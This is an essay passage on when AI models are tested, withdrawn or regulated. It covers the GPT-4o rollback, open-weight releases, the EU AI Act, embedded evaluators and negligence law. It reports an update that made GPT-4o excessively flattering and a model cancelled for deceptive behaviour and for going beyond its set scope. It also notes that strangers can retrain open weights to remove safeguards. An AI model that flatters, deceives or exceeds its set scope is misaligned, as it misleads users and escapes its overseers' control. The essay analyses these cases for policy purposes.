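Testing is worth more if somebody can still act on the result, and companies have repeatedly shown that they can withdraw a model after release. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. By OpenAI's account, some expert testers had felt before release that something was off, but its user trials had looked good. Those trials compared a small share of users who had the update with users who did not, but they measured whether people liked the replies, which favored flattering ones.

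GPT-4o later showed how attached users can become to one model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and some users protested so strongly that it restored the model for paying customers within days. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when only about one user in a thousand was still choosing it each day. Some of those people were very unhappy, but OpenAI could go ahead because the other users had already moved to newer models.

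A newer model can also become unavailable while people are still discovering it. Users lost access to Claude Fable 5 soon after its launch in 2026. The suspension was temporary, and participants in METR's pilot later worked with the model.

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra before its public release because the model behaved deceptively, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026). Mesazhi's *Sa njerëz e shfrytëzojnë ChatGPT gjatë javës?* reports OpenAI's explanation that, in tests, the model too often went beyond the scope it had been set. At Dev Day, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, which it said followed instructions better and performed almost as well as its flagship model at a fifth of the cost.

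These episodes are good evidence that a company can still reverse or stop a release. In most of them, though, the company had something else to offer, so users had to switch models but could keep using AI. A fault common to every leading model would be harder to deal with, because the only remedy might be to stop using AI. *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses*, in Texas Border Business, summarises a US Chamber of Commerce survey in which 78% of small businesses that use AI said that limiting their access would slow their growth, and 75% said it would hurt their profits. The Chamber lobbies for business, and firms tend to exaggerate the harm a restriction would do them. Even so, a government that wanted to restrict AI across the board would meet far more resistance than OpenAI met over GPT-4o.

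OpenAI also made each of these decisions itself. A customer who thought GPT-4o was harmful could stop using it but could not make OpenAI withdraw it, and competition makes companies less willing to withdraw popular products.

### Models that anyone can copy

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, change it and pass it on. The developer can take down its own copy but cannot remove the others.

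In December 2023 researchers at Stanford reported that a dataset used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 contained images of child sexual abuse, and urged websites to stop distributing versions of the model that lacked safeguards. In August 2024 Runway, one of the companies behind the model, deleted its copy from the main site for sharing AI models, but other people had copies and uploaded them again.

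A developer can't withdraw a model's weights after publishing them, so the decision to release them is irreversible in Eckermann and Willan's sense, and their reasoning favours waiting for evidence. The developer also can't release the weights in stages, because anyone in the first group can pass them on to everyone else. Strangers can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, so testing it with the safeguards working doesn't show what people will be able to do with it. A careful developer would do that retraining itself before release and test the result.

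A developer can't withdraw a model after publishing its weights, but publication makes the model's effects easier to measure. A researcher can download the model, keep that exact version for ten years and repeat any experiment on it. The Wisconsin hospitals couldn't do this with their AI note-taking tool, because the vendor could change it without notice. When a company retires a model that ran only on its own servers, outside researchers can no longer check claims about it.

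### When the law requires an evaluation

Left to themselves, companies choose when to evaluate. Legislators have begun to fix the moment for them.

The EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, which includes attacking them to find weaknesses, and must report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Several leading developers have signed a code of practice that calls for a full risk assessment before a model goes on sale in the EU, and for lighter checks at points the company sets in advance, such as when training has used a certain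 amount of computing power. This schedule is close to testing "early and often".

For high-risk uses, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, the EU has instead postponed most of the detailed testing and documentation duties it had set for companies. These were due to begin in August 2026 and will now begin in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Supporters of the delay argued that the technical standards for testing were not ready, which is the usual argument for waiting. Meanwhile employers and banks keep installing the software. The Act as first written exempts most systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly. If that exemption moves with the dates, each year of delay adds another year's systems that may never have to meet the duties.

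In the United States, the states have acted first. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish how they manage the risk of catastrophic harm and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. It mainly requires disclosure, so a company that accurately describes weak tests may still comply. Illinois will require audits, but only from 2028. By then many of the models now in use will have been off the market for a year or more, so the audits will do more to improve companies' procedures than to find faults in today's products.

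#### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. The promise is voluntary, but evaluators inside a company can examine a model before its release, even during training, and can examine models that only the staff use.

METR's investigation at Anthropic, which became public in November, suggests what such people can find. The work had been going on for months, so it may have started before the pledge. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's conclusion that AI capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration. Evidence from unreleased Anthropic models, which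 outsiders could not have had, raised the estimate.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, then compared the report with Anthropic's published safety policy. It looked to her as if AI research had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Although the policy had set the threshold in advance, the outside evaluators' report still seems to have arrived after the threshold was crossed. Part of the difficulty is that the estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3, so reasonable people could disagree for months about whether a twofold acceleration had happened.

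METR also said that some of the findings that had most influenced its conclusions about risk were redacted from the public report, and Mowshowitz complains that the missing parts include the analysis of what might slow progress down. Companies have good reasons to keep some research secret, but a reader who can't see the main evidence has to trust METR's judgement, and an embedded evaluator is a much weaker check if it can't publish unwelcome findings.

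### What reasonable care requires

Most of these laws are new, but American developers could already be held liable under negligence law for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care. A developer accused of releasing a model without enough testing might answer that the tests available at the time were premature. Courts have rarely applied negligence law to AI developers, so legal writers reason from older cases, which give this defense only limited support.

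In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owners liable even though few owners fitted radios at the time, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By the same reasoning, an AI company could not avoid liability merely by showing that its rivals tested no more than it did.

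In a 1947 case about a drifting barge, Hand later wrote that an owner who skips a precaution is careless if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. In the invented example of a new model, two more months of testing cost more than the damage they prevented on average if a fault would do £1 billion of harm, and less if it would do £10 billion. By Hand's rule, a developer who skipped the tests would be careless only in the second case. Courts rarely have such exact figures, but the rule shows that "premature" is a good defence when a test could not have changed the decision, because such a test prevents no harm. The developer has to make that argument for each test. It is persuasive for tests of long-term effects on jobs and much less so for tests of whether a model will help with a cyberattack.

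A company that tests for a danger creates a record showing that it knew about the danger, which gives it a reason not to test. An asbestos case, *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), partly addresses this problem. The court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and required them to test their products in proportion to the danger, so they could not avoid liability by choosing not to find out.

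Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024) apply these principles to AI in *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*. They conclude that developers face a considerable risk of liability under existing law, especially if they release models without following the industry's leading safety practices, though they stress how uncertain the outcome of any case would be. Published safety policies probably add to that risk, because a claimant who can show that a company skipped a test its own policy promised has an easier argument than one who has to persuade a jury that the test was worth doing.

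A developer that calls a test premature still has a duty of reasonable care, but that care takes a different form. If nobody can yet measure a harm before release, the developer can still start with a small release, monitor the model, and keep the ability to switch it off. A developer that says it is too early to know, and then gives the model to hundreds of millions of people in one day, undermines its own defence. One that publishes the weights gives up the ability to switch the model off, so it has more reason to be thorough beforehand. The duty may also continue after release. Courts in many American states expect sellers to warn customers about dangers they discover later, and a company with a billion users would find it hard to claim that it had no way to look for them.

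Gabriel Weil, a law professor, doubts that negligence law is enough. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) he points out that an injured person has to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. If nobody knows how to make a powerful system safe, there may be no such precaution, and the developer would owe nothing. He would treat the most dangerous AI work as courts treat the use of explosives, where whoever does the blasting pays for the damage, however careful they were. A developer would then gain nothing in court by arguing that a test was premature, and would have to weigh the whole expected damage against the profit from releasing early. Weil recognises that a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets, so he suggests compulsory insurance, and extra damages in smaller cases that could easily have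 been much worse.
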